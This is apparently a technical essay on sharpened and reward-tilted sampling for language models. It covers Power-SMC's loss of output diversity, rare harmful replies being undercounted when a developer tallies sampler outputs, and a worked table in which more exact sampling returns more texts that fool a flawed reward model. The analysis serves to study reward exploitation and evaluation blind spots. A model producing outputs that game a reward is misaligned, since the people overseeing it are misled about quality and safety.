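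They also write that Power-SMC preserves the diversity of the base model's outputs. If this means that it preserves the base model's distribution, it would be false even for an exact sampler, because raising probabilities to the fourth power turns a 2 to 1 ratio between two texts into 16 to 1. Keeping the base model's proportions requires both a small sampling error and a target distribution that preserves them, such as the base model restricted to texts that pass a test.

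Estimates of how often something occurs are even more sensitive. In the example with three openings, λ = 4 gives the best accuracy but makes opening C about 500 times too rare. If C were a kind of harmful reply, a developer who counted it in the sampler's outputs would conclude that it almost never happens.

Training on the samples can make an omission permanent. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues suggest using their sampler to generate data for reinforcement learning. A model that learns from outputs without C will produce C less often, so the next round of sampling is less likely to include it. Some lost variety may be acceptable if the aim is only to raise accuracy on similar problems.

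### When the reward is wrong

As noted earlier, a more accurate sampler can do more harm when the reward favours the wrong texts. Suppose the base model produces ordinary texts 89.9% of the time, good ones 10%, and with probability 0.1% a text that is bad but fools the reward model. Their potentials are 1, 10 and 1,000. For importance sampling from the base model:

| K | Good texts returned | Texts that fool the reward | Total variation from target |
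|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 47% | 8% | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 27% | 0.07 |
| No sampling error | 34% | 34% | 0 |

As the batch size K grows, the sampling error keeps falling, but the share of good texts rises and then falls. Small batches find the good texts, which are fairly common, and usually miss the rare ones that exploit the reward. The later decline is due to the potential, though a developer who saw the results at K = 1,000 might blame the sampler.

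In the experiments on λ, the reward model was imperfect and a distribution further from the target gave better answers, which may be an example of this. But the target was the set of correct solutions, so the improvement came from distorting the scores rather than from sampling less accurately.

Another hint comes from Qwen3-4B, a model trained to reason at length. On HumanEval, Azizi and colleagues measured 46.8% for plain sampling, 45.7% for Metropolis–Hastings sampling of the sharpened target, and 50.6% for Power-SMC. They argue that strong sharpening makes this model finish its reasoning too soon, and that Power-SMC avoids this by raising the exponent gradually. This leaves the final target unchanged, so if their explanation is right, Power-SMC did better because it had not fully reached its target. Alternatively, Power-SMC may have been the more accurate sampler, and Metropolis–Hastings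 may not have converged. The gap between Metropolis–Hastings and plain sampling is about two problems out of 164, too small to support either explanation.

A direct test would keep the flawed reward fixed and vary only the sampling error. The developer would choose prompts on which rejection sampling can practically draw exact samples from the reward-tilted target. A better judge, such as hidden unit tests or human readers, would then grade both the exact samples and the sampler's outputs at several particle counts K. If the exact samples scored lower than the outputs at K = 10, more particles would be making the text worse, and the money would be better spent on the reward model.
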